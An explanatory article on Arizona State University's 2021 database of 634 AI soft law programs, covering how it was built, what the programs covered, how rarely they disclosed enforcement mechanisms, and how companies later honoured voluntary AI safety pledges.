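# Arizona State University's database of AI soft law programs

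## What soft law is and how the database was built

Arizona State University's database of AI soft law is a public catalogue of 634 programs that set expectations for how people build or use artificial intelligence but that no government can directly enforce. The programs include company principles, technical standards and national strategies. A team led by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher, and Gary Marchant, a law professor, compiled the database at the university's Center for Law, Science and Innovation and released it in 2021. The most recent programs are from December 2019, so the catalogue describes AI governance before ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act.

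### Soft law, hard law and the pacing problem

Gutierrez and Marchant's *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, a spreadsheet drawn from the database, defines soft law as a program that "sets substantive expectations, but is not directly enforceable by government". A standard example is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The principles set high-level norms for managing AI, but companies cannot be fined for ignoring them. Hard law covers statutes, regulations, court decisions and anything else that courts and public authorities can enforce, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, which lets regulators fine companies that break it.

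The word "directly" is the hardest part of the definition. Gutierrez explained to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that soft law covers efforts whose implementation does not rely on a government fee or penalty. An insurer can still refuse cover for non-compliance. Marchant pointed out in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute in New York, that the US Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then doesn't. The Commission would be enforcing the general law against deceptive business practices, so the code itself is still soft law.

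A program can be soft law no matter who writes it. A transport ministry makes soft law when it publishes guidelines for testing driverless cars with no regulation behind them, though people often equate soft law with industry self-regulation. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also counted Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, first published in 1942, and ethical rules that engineers code into AI systems as soft law. The database is narrower in practice, and its oldest entry dates from 2001.

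Marchant argues for using rules without penalties because of the pacing problem. He wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that this problem arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Gutierrez explained in the Carnegie Council interview that a new technology needs money and ideas, while a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign it and the affected interests to accept it. Laws can also become outdated once they are in force. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law, banned any additive that caused cancer in animals. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, yet Congress did not update the rule until 1996.

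Marchant also identified obstacles to regulating AI that have little to do with speed. AI applications cut across industries and agencies, and no existing regulator was responsible for some of the concerns, such as biased algorithms or technological unemployment. The risks were uncertain, and governments were reluctant to hold back their own firms in international competition. He concluded that, barring a disaster, comprehensive regulation would not come for some time and soft law would fill most of the gap until then. He called soft law a "second best" solution and still thought governments should regulate particular AI applications wherever they could.

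Much of his case rests on experience with earlier technologies. At an off-the-record meeting some 15 years before the 2021 interview, US federal agencies told him that they could not regulate nanotechnology without agreed definitions and measurement methods, that this would take about ten years, and that until then they would rely mainly on soft law alongside existing rules. In September 2021 he wrote that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. This is good evidence that regulation was slow, though it doesn't establish that the delay did harm. The gap for AI may also be smaller than the phrase "pacing problem" suggests. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that about 88% of the regulatory gaps AI creates in the United States need only a clarification or amendment of existing law, leaving about 12% that need new law. Amendments still have to pass the same legislature, however,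 so they may also be slow.

### The project, its people and its funding

Marchant began the project around 2019 as a study of soft law's past, present and future. The work on the past came first and appeared in a special issue of the law and technology journal *Jurimetrics*, which the university announced in ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021). Diana Bowman wrote on nanotechnology, Yvonne Stevens on the life sciences, Cary Coglianese on environmental technologies and Adam Thierer on information and communication technologies. In the closing article, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (2020), Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas discussed what those histories might mean for AI.

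The database was the second phase. The case studies led the team, when building it, to check whether each program's public documents disclosed any means of implementing or enforcing the program.

In the third phase, the team looked for ways to make future programs more effective and credible. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) describe two workshops, one in Washington on 9 January 2020 and one online on 9 October 2020, and introduce the articles that resulted from them. ASU Law said the database took a year and a half, which means the phases overlapped and the team was collecting ideas for improving AI soft law well before it had finished counting the existing programs. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) returned to the theme in *Soft Law 2.0*, named after their proposal that every program should include incentives and enforcement mechanisms from the start.

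According to Marchant, Gutierrez did most of the work on the database. Gutierrez had a doctorate in policy analysis from the Pardee RAND Graduate School and later worked on AI policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Marchant, the center's faculty director, had practised environmental and administrative law in Washington. He was also helping to write soft law while he studied it. He chaired a working group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that was drafting a recommended practice for how organisations govern AI. The project's spreadsheet credits seven other key contributors: Joshua Abbott (the center's executive director), Matthew Ruth, Kaylee Hoffner, Alexander Kearl, Alec Carden, Timmy Lee and Morgan Stevens. Grant money also paid law students to gather and analyse data.

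That money came from the Charles Koch Foundation, the philanthropy of the American industrialist Charles Koch. The foundation later gave another $430,000, for work that Arizona State University's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2* dates from 1 January 2023 to 31 August 2024. (The "Phase 2" of that title can't mean the database, which had come out in 2021.)

The foundation that funded the project is known for backing free-market causes, and the university presented the project as a study of alternatives to regulation that "can hinder innovation". Two contributors to the 2021 special issue, Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley, worked at the Charles Koch Institute, a sister organisation. They recommended soft law for commercial facial recognition but hard law for government use. These ties matter little for the counts, because the data are public and anyone can compare an entry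 with the original document. They are more of a reason to be careful with the policy conclusions that the authors draw from the counts.

### How the team searched and labelled

The team used a scoping review, a broad search meant to map what exists in a field. This method can show how many programs there are and what they cover, but it is not designed to measure whether they work.

A document entered the database if it fit the definition of soft law, emphasised the governance or management of an AI method or application, and was published by 31 December 2019. The second condition seems to rule out, say, a general privacy code that mentions algorithms once. The team called the result a "snapshot", and it was already well over a year old when people first saw it. In July 2021 Gutierrez said he would not be surprised if 200 more programs had appeared since the cut-off.

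Labelling then went on at two levels. Fourteen variables characterise each program as a whole, covering such things as where it came from, what type of program it is and whom its authors hoped to influence. The team also went through the text and tagged passages by subject, using 15 broad themes and 78 sub-themes beneath them. Transparency and explainability is a theme, for example, and AI literacy is a sub-theme. The sum is

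14 variables + 15 themes + 78 sub-themes = 107 labels,

which is where the "up to 107 variables and themes" in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the authors' launch article, comes from.

The tagging produces both counts of excerpts and shares of programs, which are easy to confuse. *Soft law 2.0*, the team's summary for the OECD's AI policy website, gives 815 excerpts on education and the displacement of labour. Since there are only 634 programs, some must have supplied more than one excerpt, and a single long report can raise the total. For general transparency, the summary gives a share of programs, 43%, in which a long report counts the same as a one-page statement. The two figures therefore can't be compared to rank the subjects.

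The labels mostly record what a program is and which topics it covers, so a program with sixty labels is not necessarily better than one with twelve. Marchant later described this labeling loosely when he wrote that the team had "tested" the programs against more than 100 criteria.

The team also kept the programs' AI-related text, so other people can use it to study questions the labels don't cover. For *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), Gutierrez searched this text for statements about how organisations buy AI systems. The accompanying spreadsheet lists the programs that mention procurement and classifies their statements.

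### One entry: the OECD AI Principles

*Soft law 2.0* uses the OECD AI Principles as a running example, and from it one can put together most of an entry.

| Feature | How the team coded it |
|---|---|
| Origin | International |
| Author | Multilateral government body |
| Year of publication | 2019 |
| Type | Principles (implied by the title and the description) |
| Intended influence | Outside parties, and not only the OECD itself |
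| Themes found in the text | 10 of 15 |
| Sub-themes found in the text | 18 of 78 |

Most of this takes little judgement. The OECD's members are governments on several continents, so the team assigned the Principles to no single country, and the year is a matter of record. Intended influence is harder to judge. The team put Google's AI principles among the programs meant only for an organisation's own staff, although Google's chief executive had announced them publicly and, according to the summary, they let the public know what to expect from the company. Another coder could reasonably have decided that Google also hoped to influence people outside the company. The theme counts also depend on judgement, since someone has to decide whether a sentence about, say, explaining decisions to users belongs under transparency, ethics or both.

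The counts of 10 and 18 show that the Principles touch on two-thirds of the team's themes, but not how demanding the text is on any of them.

### How it differs from earlier inventories, and its limits

Other groups had already been collecting AI guidelines, mostly ethical ones. The research group AlgorithmWatch kept an inventory of more than 150 frameworks, Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed about 80 documents in 2019, and a team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36. These researchers looked for values that the documents shared, and Jobin's team found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy.

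Gutierrez said in the Carnegie Council interview that the Arizona database was the first to look at all types of soft law together, including codes of conduct and private standards. That may be a little strong, since a 2020 Council of Europe report by Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had also used a scoping review to map soft law from governmental and non-governmental organisations. However, that report was about the ethical use of AI, while the Arizona team required only that a program deal with governing AI, whether or not it mentioned ethics. The difference in coverage is large, because principles account for 158 of the 634 programs and a catalogue of principles alone would have missed the other three-quarters.

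The database covers many types of program, but Gutierrez acknowledged that the team had concentrated mainly on those in English and had used Google Translate for the others it found. Machine translation can blur distinctions that the coding depends on, such as whether a ministry "should" or "must" do something. The search is probably a bigger concern, because it may have missed programs in other languages entirely. If the database has few entries for a country, that country may have produced little soft law, or produced it in a language the team did not search well.

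The team also worked from public documents. This does little harm to the data on principles and standards, since a program that hopes to influence outsiders has to be public. It matters more for the data on how they are carried out, because a company may have an ethics committee with real power and never mention it on its website. Gutierrez said that some programs might have enforcement mechanisms "that we are not privy to because nobody bothered to publish". The database can therefore show how many programs disclose a mechanism, but not how many have one.

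The published totals count every program once, whatever its size or backing. The OECD Principles, backed by dozens of governments, add one to the count, and so do Deutsche Telekom's guidelines for its own employees. A draft like the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which by 2019 ran to more than 250 pages and drew on more than 250 experts, would also count as one. Equal counting is defensible in a survey of the field, since any weighting would have needed a measure of importance that nobody had. But a government's or an industry's share of the entries is therefore only a share of documents, and it can be a poor guide to whose rules people followed.

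## How far soft law reached by the end of 2019

Nearly all of the 634 programs were recent when the team counted them. *Soft law 2.0* reports only 20 from 2001 to 2014, the first of them from a government outside the United States. About 90% date from 2017 to 2019, according to the launch article for Brookings. That is roughly 190 programs a year, compared with fewer than two a year before 2015.

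The figures for growth in the number of programs don't quite agree. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that about 90% of the programs appeared between 2016 and 2019, which fits the Brookings figure only if very few appeared in 2016. *Soft law 2.0* gives the share for 2015 to 2019 as "over 94%", but the 20 earlier programs make up only about 3% of the database, so it should be close to 97%. Up to 18 programs seem to fall in neither period, perhaps because they have no date. These discrepancies are too small to affect the trend.

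Gutierrez attributed the growth to the widening gap between AI and the law. The timing alone can't confirm this, because AI was also spreading into many more products in those years, and some organisations may have copied their peers. The team may also have missed some older programs, since web pages disappear and a document from 2005 might have discussed "expert systems" without mentioning AI. But the team would have to have missed a great many to account for a hundredfold rise. Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, also told Tech Monitor in 2021 that the first AI ethics guidelines had appeared five to six years earlier.

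### Where the programs came from

The programs come from 64 countries and regions, according to ASU Law and to Gutierrez in The Regulatory Review. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said "about 65 jurisdictions", presumably rounding. The total includes regions, so the number of countries is somewhat lower.

About 54% of the programs come from the United States, international organisations or Europe. The team published only percentages for these three origins, which correspond to 163 American, 105 international and 70 European programs. Many others come from Central and East Asia and the Pacific. The fewest come from Sub-Saharan Africa, where the team found programs only in Kenya and Mauritius, and South Asia, where it found them only in India.

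The team could have missed programs from many countries because it relied on English. This is less likely for Kenya, Mauritius and India, whose governments publish much of their work in English. The gap between rich and poor countries is therefore probably real, though the database can't show its exact size.

*Governance Gaps* (2025), a report from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, covers 734 AI initiatives in 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024. That is 100 more than the Arizona database contains, but the difference does not measure growth over those five years because the two counts used different criteria. The institute looked for policy instruments intended to improve safety and alignment, while the Arizona team looked for soft law of every kind.

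### Who led them

Governments acting alone led 36% of the programs, according to the Brookings article. Alliances of governments, companies and non-profits led 21%, and alliances of companies and non-profits led 12%. *Soft law 2.0* gives the government share less precisely, as "approximately one-third". Gutierrez's "40-something percent" in the Carnegie Council interview matches neither the 36% for governments alone nor the 57% that includes the three-sector alliances. The 36% is safer than his spoken figure because it comes from a written article.

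Gutierrez said the size of the government share surprised the team. Soft law is commonly seen as industry self-regulation, and on that view a government has little reason to write voluntary rules when it can pass binding ones. Gutierrez said governments do so anyway to warn firms that hard law is coming and to tell them what the authorities expect in the meantime. For example, about 14 or 15 countries had guidelines for developing, testing and launching fully autonomous vehicles. These suggested what firms should do and what information they should report, but no specific national regulation required it. Marchant perhaps had less reason to be surprised, since American agencies had told him years earlier that they would rely on soft law for nanotechnology.

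The mix of leaders varied a great deal by origin:

| Who led the program | United States | International | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| Private sector alone | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Non-profits alone | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Non-profits and private sector | 21% | 10% | 11% |
| Government, non-profits and private sector | 9% | 50% | 17% |
| Government and one other sector | 10% | 6% | 13% |
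| *Any government involvement* | *43%* | *81%* | *81%* |

Companies alone led 40 of the programs in these three groups, and 38 of those came from the United States, where they made up less than a quarter of all programs. Gutierrez described the American programs as evenly split, with "20-something percent" each for government, companies and non-profits, but non-profits reach that level only if one counts their alliances with companies.

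He also said that governments led the "vast majority" of European programs, which he attributed to Europe leaning towards precaution while the United States is more hands-off. Governments alone led only about half of the European programs, so "vast majority" is right only if alliances count. A bigger problem is that "Europe" in the data seems to mean Europe-wide bodies, such as the European Union and the Council of Europe, and not the sum of European countries. The Brookings article lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe, and Gutierrez counted the Vatican as its own jurisdiction. Europe-wide bodies consist of governments, so one would expect governments to lead their programs whatever Europeans think about precaution. Governments were also involved in 81% of the international programs, the same share as in Europe, and a European philosophy cannot explain that. Comparing the United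 States with France or Germany would be a fairer test of his explanation.

Governments led a larger share of programs outside the three largest origins than within them. Acting alone, they led about 30% of the programs from those three and 36% of all programs, which implies that they led about 43% of the programs from everywhere else.

### What types of program they were

The team sorted the programs into seven types:

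| Type | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programs | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 2% |

The largest type is also the least like law. A national AI strategy may be mostly a plan for research funding and training, with little for a company to comply with. National strategies also naturally come from governments, so counting them as soft law probably helps to explain why governments ranked first. The types that usually give a firm something specific to do or avoid (standards, codes, certification and moratoriums) add up to 111 programs, or about 18%.

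About 520 of the programs, or 82%, were meant to influence outsiders as well as the organisation that created them. The other 18% were purely internal. The 82% reflects intent, because the team coded the documents' purpose and had no data on whether outsiders took any notice.

The main limit of all these counts is that they don't measure how much conduct soft law governed. That would require knowing which organisations had adopted each program and whether they then behaved differently. The team had some of this information for individual cases. For example, Gutierrez said that 42 countries had adopted the OECD AI Principles, which suggests far more reach than a typical entry has. But a government's endorsement doesn't show that companies in that country changed how they build AI.

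### What they were about

The team tagged education and the displacement of labour more often than any other theme, in 815 excerpts. Transparency and explainability came second and ethics third. General transparency was the most common sub-theme, followed by general mentions of discrimination and bias and then AI literacy.

All 815 excerpts could have come from 163 programs, about a quarter of the database, if each program that raised the subject supplied five. General transparency, the most common of the 78 sub-themes, appeared in 43% of the programs, or about 270, so no sub-theme appeared in a majority. Earlier studies of ethics guidelines might lead one to expect more agreement, although dividing the subjects so finely makes each one look rarer. For example, a program could discuss explainability at length and still not count under general transparency.

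Labour is prominent in the Arizona database, which contains many strategies, and these tend to discuss schools and workforces. The team's theme also combines education with displacement, so many of the 815 excerpts may be about teaching people to use AI, with little about those who lose their jobs to it. The prominence of labour therefore need not contradict Hagendorff, who told Tech Monitor, when talking about ethical values, that labour displacement was among the issues that are "very often severely neglected".

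### What they said about procurement

In a later analysis for The Regulatory Review, Gutierrez examined what the programs recommended about procurement. He found the word "procurement" 84 times in 44 programs, about 7% of the database, and compiled 86 relevant statements. The share of programs that dealt with buying AI is probably higher, since a search for one word would miss programs that used only "purchasing" or "tenders".

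Governments made 48% of the statements alone and another 40% jointly with others. Most of the statements (72%) were guidance for those within the author's own sphere of influence, such as a government's own agencies. Another 22% addressed outsiders, and 6% addressed both. In the database as a whole, by contrast, most programs aimed to influence outsiders. But an internal procurement rule can also strongly affect outsiders, because a supplier who wants the contract has to meet the buyer's conditions. Gutierrez similarly argued that governments, as large customers, can create incentives for firms to use AI responsibly.

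He also classified the statements by purpose, allowing up to two for each:

- **Improving how organisations buy (66%).** The British government and the World Economic Forum advised public agencies to keep testing an AI tool throughout its life, and to require open licensing terms so that they would not depend on one vendor.
- **Creating more soft law (30%).** C-Minds, a non-profit, asked the Mexican government to develop guidelines for "smart AI procurement".
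- **Protecting rights (27%).** UNESCO recommended that governments use public procurement and funding to promote gender equality in AI.
- **Speeding up the technology (17%).** France wanted its procurement policies to support European industries, and South Korea wanted its businesses to "establish early dominance".

The French and Korean statements are industrial policy. They set out what a government hopes to achieve and place no obvious restraint on anyone who builds AI. So a program can meet the team's definition of soft law even if much of its text has nothing to do with managing risk.

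### Too many programs to follow

Marchant saw a problem in the size of the database. He considered it a benefit that anyone can write soft law, but it also means that organisations keep producing more of it. "You can't follow 600-something programs," he said in the Carnegie Council interview, and he asked how a company was supposed to choose among them. He had seen the same problem with nanotechnology, where a firm might face about eight different standards for risk management alone.

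The burden on any one firm is probably smaller than the total of 634 programs suggests. A hospital software company can ignore guidelines for driverless cars, Deutsche Telekom's rules for its own staff and most foreign governments' strategies. Principles are also easy to follow, at least on paper, because so many of them are similar. Overlap is more of a burden when the documents are detailed and someone has to check compliance, as with technical standards.

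There are now many more AI standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Montreal centre that supports international work on AI policy, describes a 2024 dataset that Benjamin Faveri built with Marchant. It contains more than 1,400 AI standards from the IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the telecommunications bodies ETSI and ITU-T. The 2021 database had only 60 standards, but the increase is smaller than it looks because Faveri and Marchant included technical and "AI-related" standards, whereas the earlier team looked for programs that emphasised governance. The *AI Standards Exchange Database*, run by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has more than 870 standards and related publications, including some still under development. Nobody has a definitive count, but both of these newer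 collections are too large for a company to read in full.

Faveri and colleagues argue that this abundance has become a problem. Firms are unsure which standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Each additional standard can mean another audit, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The organisations that write standards also compete for users, and countries may favour their own standards to protect them. A new standard adds to the confusion if it differs from existing ones, but copying them entrenches them further.

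Marchant was on the advisory group for that report, so its agreement with him isn't independent support. But Daniel Schiff of Purdue University reaches a similar view in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. He writes that hundreds of potentially overlapping standards are creating redundancy, confusion and "superficial compliance". Superficial compliance is the most worrying of these for anyone who uses counts to measure governance, because a company could satisfy more standards without becoming any safer.

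Market competition may be solving part of the problem. Faveri and colleagues think a few programs have more or less won, including the OECD AI Principles and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. If most firms settle on a handful of programs, the hundreds of others will be much less of a burden, but will also provide much less protection.

A large number of standards can also leave important subjects uncovered. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (March 2026) describes a survey that found AI standards lacking, insufficient or fragmented on bias, on the origin and history of data, and on how people interact with AI. Discrimination and bias had been the second most common sub-theme in the Arizona database, yet bias still lacked adequate standards more than six years after the database's cut-off.

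## Why enforcement was weak and how the authors would strengthen it

Even a good standard does little if companies can ignore it without consequence. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that the Arizona team found a disclosed means of implementation or enforcement in only 31% of the 634 programs, or about 197. The launch article for Brookings rounds this to "about 30%", and Marchant later wrote that about two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism.

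### A count of disclosures

The 31% leaves out unpublished enforcement mechanisms, so the true share of programs with one is probably higher. But a mechanism on paper may not work, and Marchant conceded that the ones the team found were "not all equally effective". The share of programs actually enforced could therefore be well below 31%. The team did not check compliance with any of the 634 programs, so the database can't show whether 31% overstates or understates enforcement.

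The team also set a low bar by counting means of implementation along with means of enforcement. A company's program could qualify by promising staff training, even if employees who ignored the training faced no consequences. But many of the strategies in the database had little to enforce, so the remaining 437 programs weren't all empty promises.

Enforcement mechanisms also appeared outside the types of program that most resemble law. Even if all 111 standards, codes, certification schemes and moratoriums disclosed one, at least 86 strategies, statements of principles or partnerships must have too.

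### Levers and roles

The team sorted the mechanisms in two ways. A mechanism is internal if it uses the organisation's own resources and external if it relies on independent third parties. It is a lever if it is an action and a role if it is a person or group who carries out such actions. That gives four cells:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Lever** | A company trains its employees to follow its AI principles | An independent auditor checks whether the company follows them |
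| **Role** | A "champion" inside the company takes responsibility for how it uses AI | A committee of outsiders supervises the program |

*Soft law 2.0* also lists budgets, indicators, internal procedures, public commitments and influence over suppliers as levers. The other roles it lists include dedicated units and senior executives committed to the program. Levers and roles depend on each other, since an audit changes nothing unless someone has the job of acting on the results.

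The authors did not always distinguish levers from roles in the same way. The OECD summary treats committees as roles, while the Brookings article lists them as levers, and Gutierrez gave a champion as an example of a lever in the interview. This doesn't affect the 31%, because a committee counts either way, but it would affect any count of the separate cells. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez 2021) examines trends in how programs used these mechanisms. The authors' shorter summaries give no frequencies for the four cells, so they don't show how much of the 31% was staff training and how much was outside auditing.

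For an outsider, the more useful distinction is between internal and external mechanisms, because a company can weaken its internal ones. Marchant cited Google's firing of some of its ethicists as one reason people distrust companies' principles. He also found that programs worked better when the chief executive supported them, and thought that giving employees a say helped. An outside committee is harder to get rid of, but it also needs power. In the special issue that Gutierrez and colleagues edited, Sara Jordan of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued that a review board for AI must have the authority to compel action. It must also settle whose work it reviews and how far ahead it looks for risks.

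### Why an organisation would comply

An organisation also needs a reason to use these mechanisms. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that it will "certainly" abandon the program if it doesn't find enforcement to be in its interest. He and his colleagues found three incentives behind successful programs for earlier technologies. A government may publish voluntary guidelines and warn firms that binding rules will follow if they don't comply. An industry may write its own rules to keep the government from legislating. Or compliance may benefit a company directly, for example by improving its reputation or protecting it in court.

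The authors cite the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels video games, as an example of an industry avoiding legislation. The games industry faced the prospect of labels mandated by Congress and preferred to design its own, so it created a rating system. Each publisher then had a reason to cooperate, because a failure of the voluntary system would have strengthened the case for a compulsory one.

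Many AI risks lack the features that helped here. Congress had a specific demand, and any shopper can see whether a game carries a label. It is much harder for an outsider to see whether an AI company tested a hiring tool for bias. The threat of legislation also has to be credible, whether an industry is trying to avoid a law or a government is using guidelines to announce one. Marchant forecast that comprehensive AI regulation was some way off, which is a problem for his theory because firms that don't expect a law have less reason to pre-empt one.

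Marchant said that the historical case studies in *Jurimetrics* contained some successes and "many examples of failure". In some failures, companies said publicly that they would follow a program and then ignored it because they had no incentive to comply. The cases covered very different problems. Thierer's study of information technology, for which he conducted dozens of interviews, alone dealt with internet domain names, online content, privacy and cybersecurity (Thierer 2021, *New Jurimetrics Article*).

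The authors' conclusion that soft law works when incentives align is plausible, but past cases are a weak test of it, because once a program has succeeded, people can nearly always find a reason why complying was worthwhile. A stronger test would be to use the incentives to predict, before a program starts, which organisations will comply and with which parts.

### Soft Law 2.0 and indirect enforcement

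In 2019 Marchant called unenforceability the "Achilles' heel" of soft law. The authors' remedy, Soft Law 2.0, would have whoever writes a program choose its incentives, levers and roles at the start. For instance, a hospital association writing rules for diagnostic AI might persuade insurers to charge compliant hospitals less, hire an outside auditor and make one doctor in each hospital responsible. The authors don't claim to know which combination works best, and they call for more experiments.

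Much of the pressure to comply would come from outsiders. Marchant's favourite example is stem cell research, where an international body writes voluntary guidelines and leading journals, including the *Nature* journals, require researchers to show that they followed them. Researchers comply because they need to publish in those journals, so no court or regulator has to act. The same method could work for academic AI research, but it would have much less effect on companies that earn their money from products, because they can announce their results on their own websites.

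Grant agencies can also make compliance a condition of funding, and companies can demand it from the firms they deal with. Marchant recalled that when he was a regulatory lawyer, some companies that worried about misuse of their products began to enforce soft law through their supply chains. An AI developer could do the same by writing a code of conduct into its contracts, monitoring how customers use its system and cutting off those who break the code. Contract law would help if a customer disputed the decision, but the main threat is losing access to the system. That threat is weak if the developer is unwilling to lose the sale or the customer can switch to a competitor.

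Governments can also enforce soft law as funders and customers. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a voluntary cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014. Three years later, the White House told federal agencies to report on how they were implementing it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets, and procurement rules extended the expectations to government contractors. Private operators of critical infrastructure can still ignore the framework. Liu attributes the difference to the government's power over its agencies and suppliers, which it lacks over a company like Facebook that doesn't depend on it as a customer. The case fits the idea of indirect enforcement only loosely, since a White House order is close to a binding rule for the agencies that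 receive it.

Insurance depends more clearly on hard law. A company buys liability insurance because a court might order it to pay damages. An insurer that is unsure of the risk can raise the premium, refuse cover or require the company to follow a safety standard first. Marchant said that insurers did this for nanotechnology before regulators were ready to act, and that it had a "huge impact" on the way many companies handled the technology.

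Tournas and Bowman's *AI Insurance* (2021) gives a more modest picture of insurers' influence. Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London published early reports on nanotechnology, largely because they feared mass lawsuits like those over asbestos. Insurers mostly kept their existing policies, with some changes. One of the few new products was a 2010 policy from Lexington Insurance for makers of nanomaterials, which the company no longer seems to offer. Tournas and Bowman suggest there may have been little need for it, as nobody had publicly reported significant claims for harm to health. This is good evidence that insurers paid attention early, but not that they changed how companies behaved. Tournas and Bowman also note that insurance has no entry in the Arizona database, though they think insurers' conditions fit its definition of soft law.

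Negligence suits rely entirely on hard law. A person injured by an AI product sues the company and has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. The claimant can point to a voluntary standard, such as one from the IEEE, and argue that a careful company would have followed it. The court need not agree, but it can treat the departure from the standard as evidence of carelessness. Companies that expect this have a reason to comply with the standard before anyone gets hurt. A detailed standard is much more useful than a principle such as "AI should be fair", because the court needs something specific to compare with what the company did. Negligence suits work badly for harms that are hard to trace to one company or to prove in court.

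The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices without an injured claimant, but only if a company has broken a promise. A company that never promised to follow a code is safe from this kind of case, and one that made only a vague promise is fairly safe. The threat of enforcement may therefore push cautious companies towards weaker commitments.

In his 2019 paper, Marchant describes most of these routes as steps that insurers, funders, courts and the Commission "could" take on AI. His precedents come from nanotechnology, stem cells and his own legal practice. The routes that could impose the largest costs on a company (negligence suits, insurance and the Commission) depend on courts or public authorities, so they can supplement hard law but not replace it.

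### Ethics washing

Critics argue that much AI soft law was never meant to change anything. Angela Daly, a legal scholar at Strathclyde University, told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to look as if it is taking action and so fend off regulation. Auditing doesn't automatically solve this, because it is unclear what an auditor should check without a binding framework.

Marchant accepts most of the criticism. When the Carnegie Council interviewer asked whether companies could misuse soft law, he replied "absolutely" and said this had also happened with the earlier technologies. He argues that principles alone are not enough, and that a program with built-in mechanisms gives the public some assurance that the organisation will apply it. He adds that self-regulation is only one part of soft law. Gutierrez and colleagues urged organisations not to spend resources on programs they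 don't intend to enforce.

This reply is only partly convincing. The authors list the wish to avoid legislation as an incentive for good soft law, but it is also the motive Daly describes. A games publisher that rates its products honestly and an AI company that publishes empty principles may both want to keep lawmakers away. They differ in whether they do what they promised, and outsiders need a way to check that. Internal mechanisms, like principles, can be for show, so independent verification matters more than the number of committees a program has.

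Marchant admitted in his September 2021 Carnegie Council article that guidelines work better when every company has an incentive to follow them, for instance because its products must work with those of others. He thought companies would be harder to persuade when AI guidelines would reduce their profits, for example by requiring them to give up ways to manipulate people. Soft Law 2.0 is therefore likely to work least well where the public most needs protection from a company's commercial interests, unless an insurer, a customer or a court can make the harmful conduct expensive.

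### How companies treated later pledges

Two sets of voluntary commitments made after the database closed allow a rough test of these ideas. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. More companies joined later, for a total of 16 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

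The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically earned credit on watermarking. Without the four watermarking indicators, it falls to about 47%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. As with the Arizona database, the researchers could see only what organisations disclosed, and a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. Scores for public reporting are clearer evidence, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has failed to comply. The average score for public reporting was 64%.

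The pattern fits the authors' view of incentives fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the others. But none of this shows that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour, because the companies with high scores may have been doing these things already. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no means of monitoring the commitments, an omission of the sort Soft Law 2.0 is supposed to prevent. The results therefore support the authors' explanation of weak enforcement more than their proposals for strengthening it.

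At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies made a commitment that was easier to check. They promised to publish a framework explaining how they would manage severe risks, including the level of risk at which they would not release a model. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six that had not. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed the commitments but are missing from both that paper's list of companies that published and its list of those that didn't. By either count, public attention was not enough to make every signatory publish a framework.

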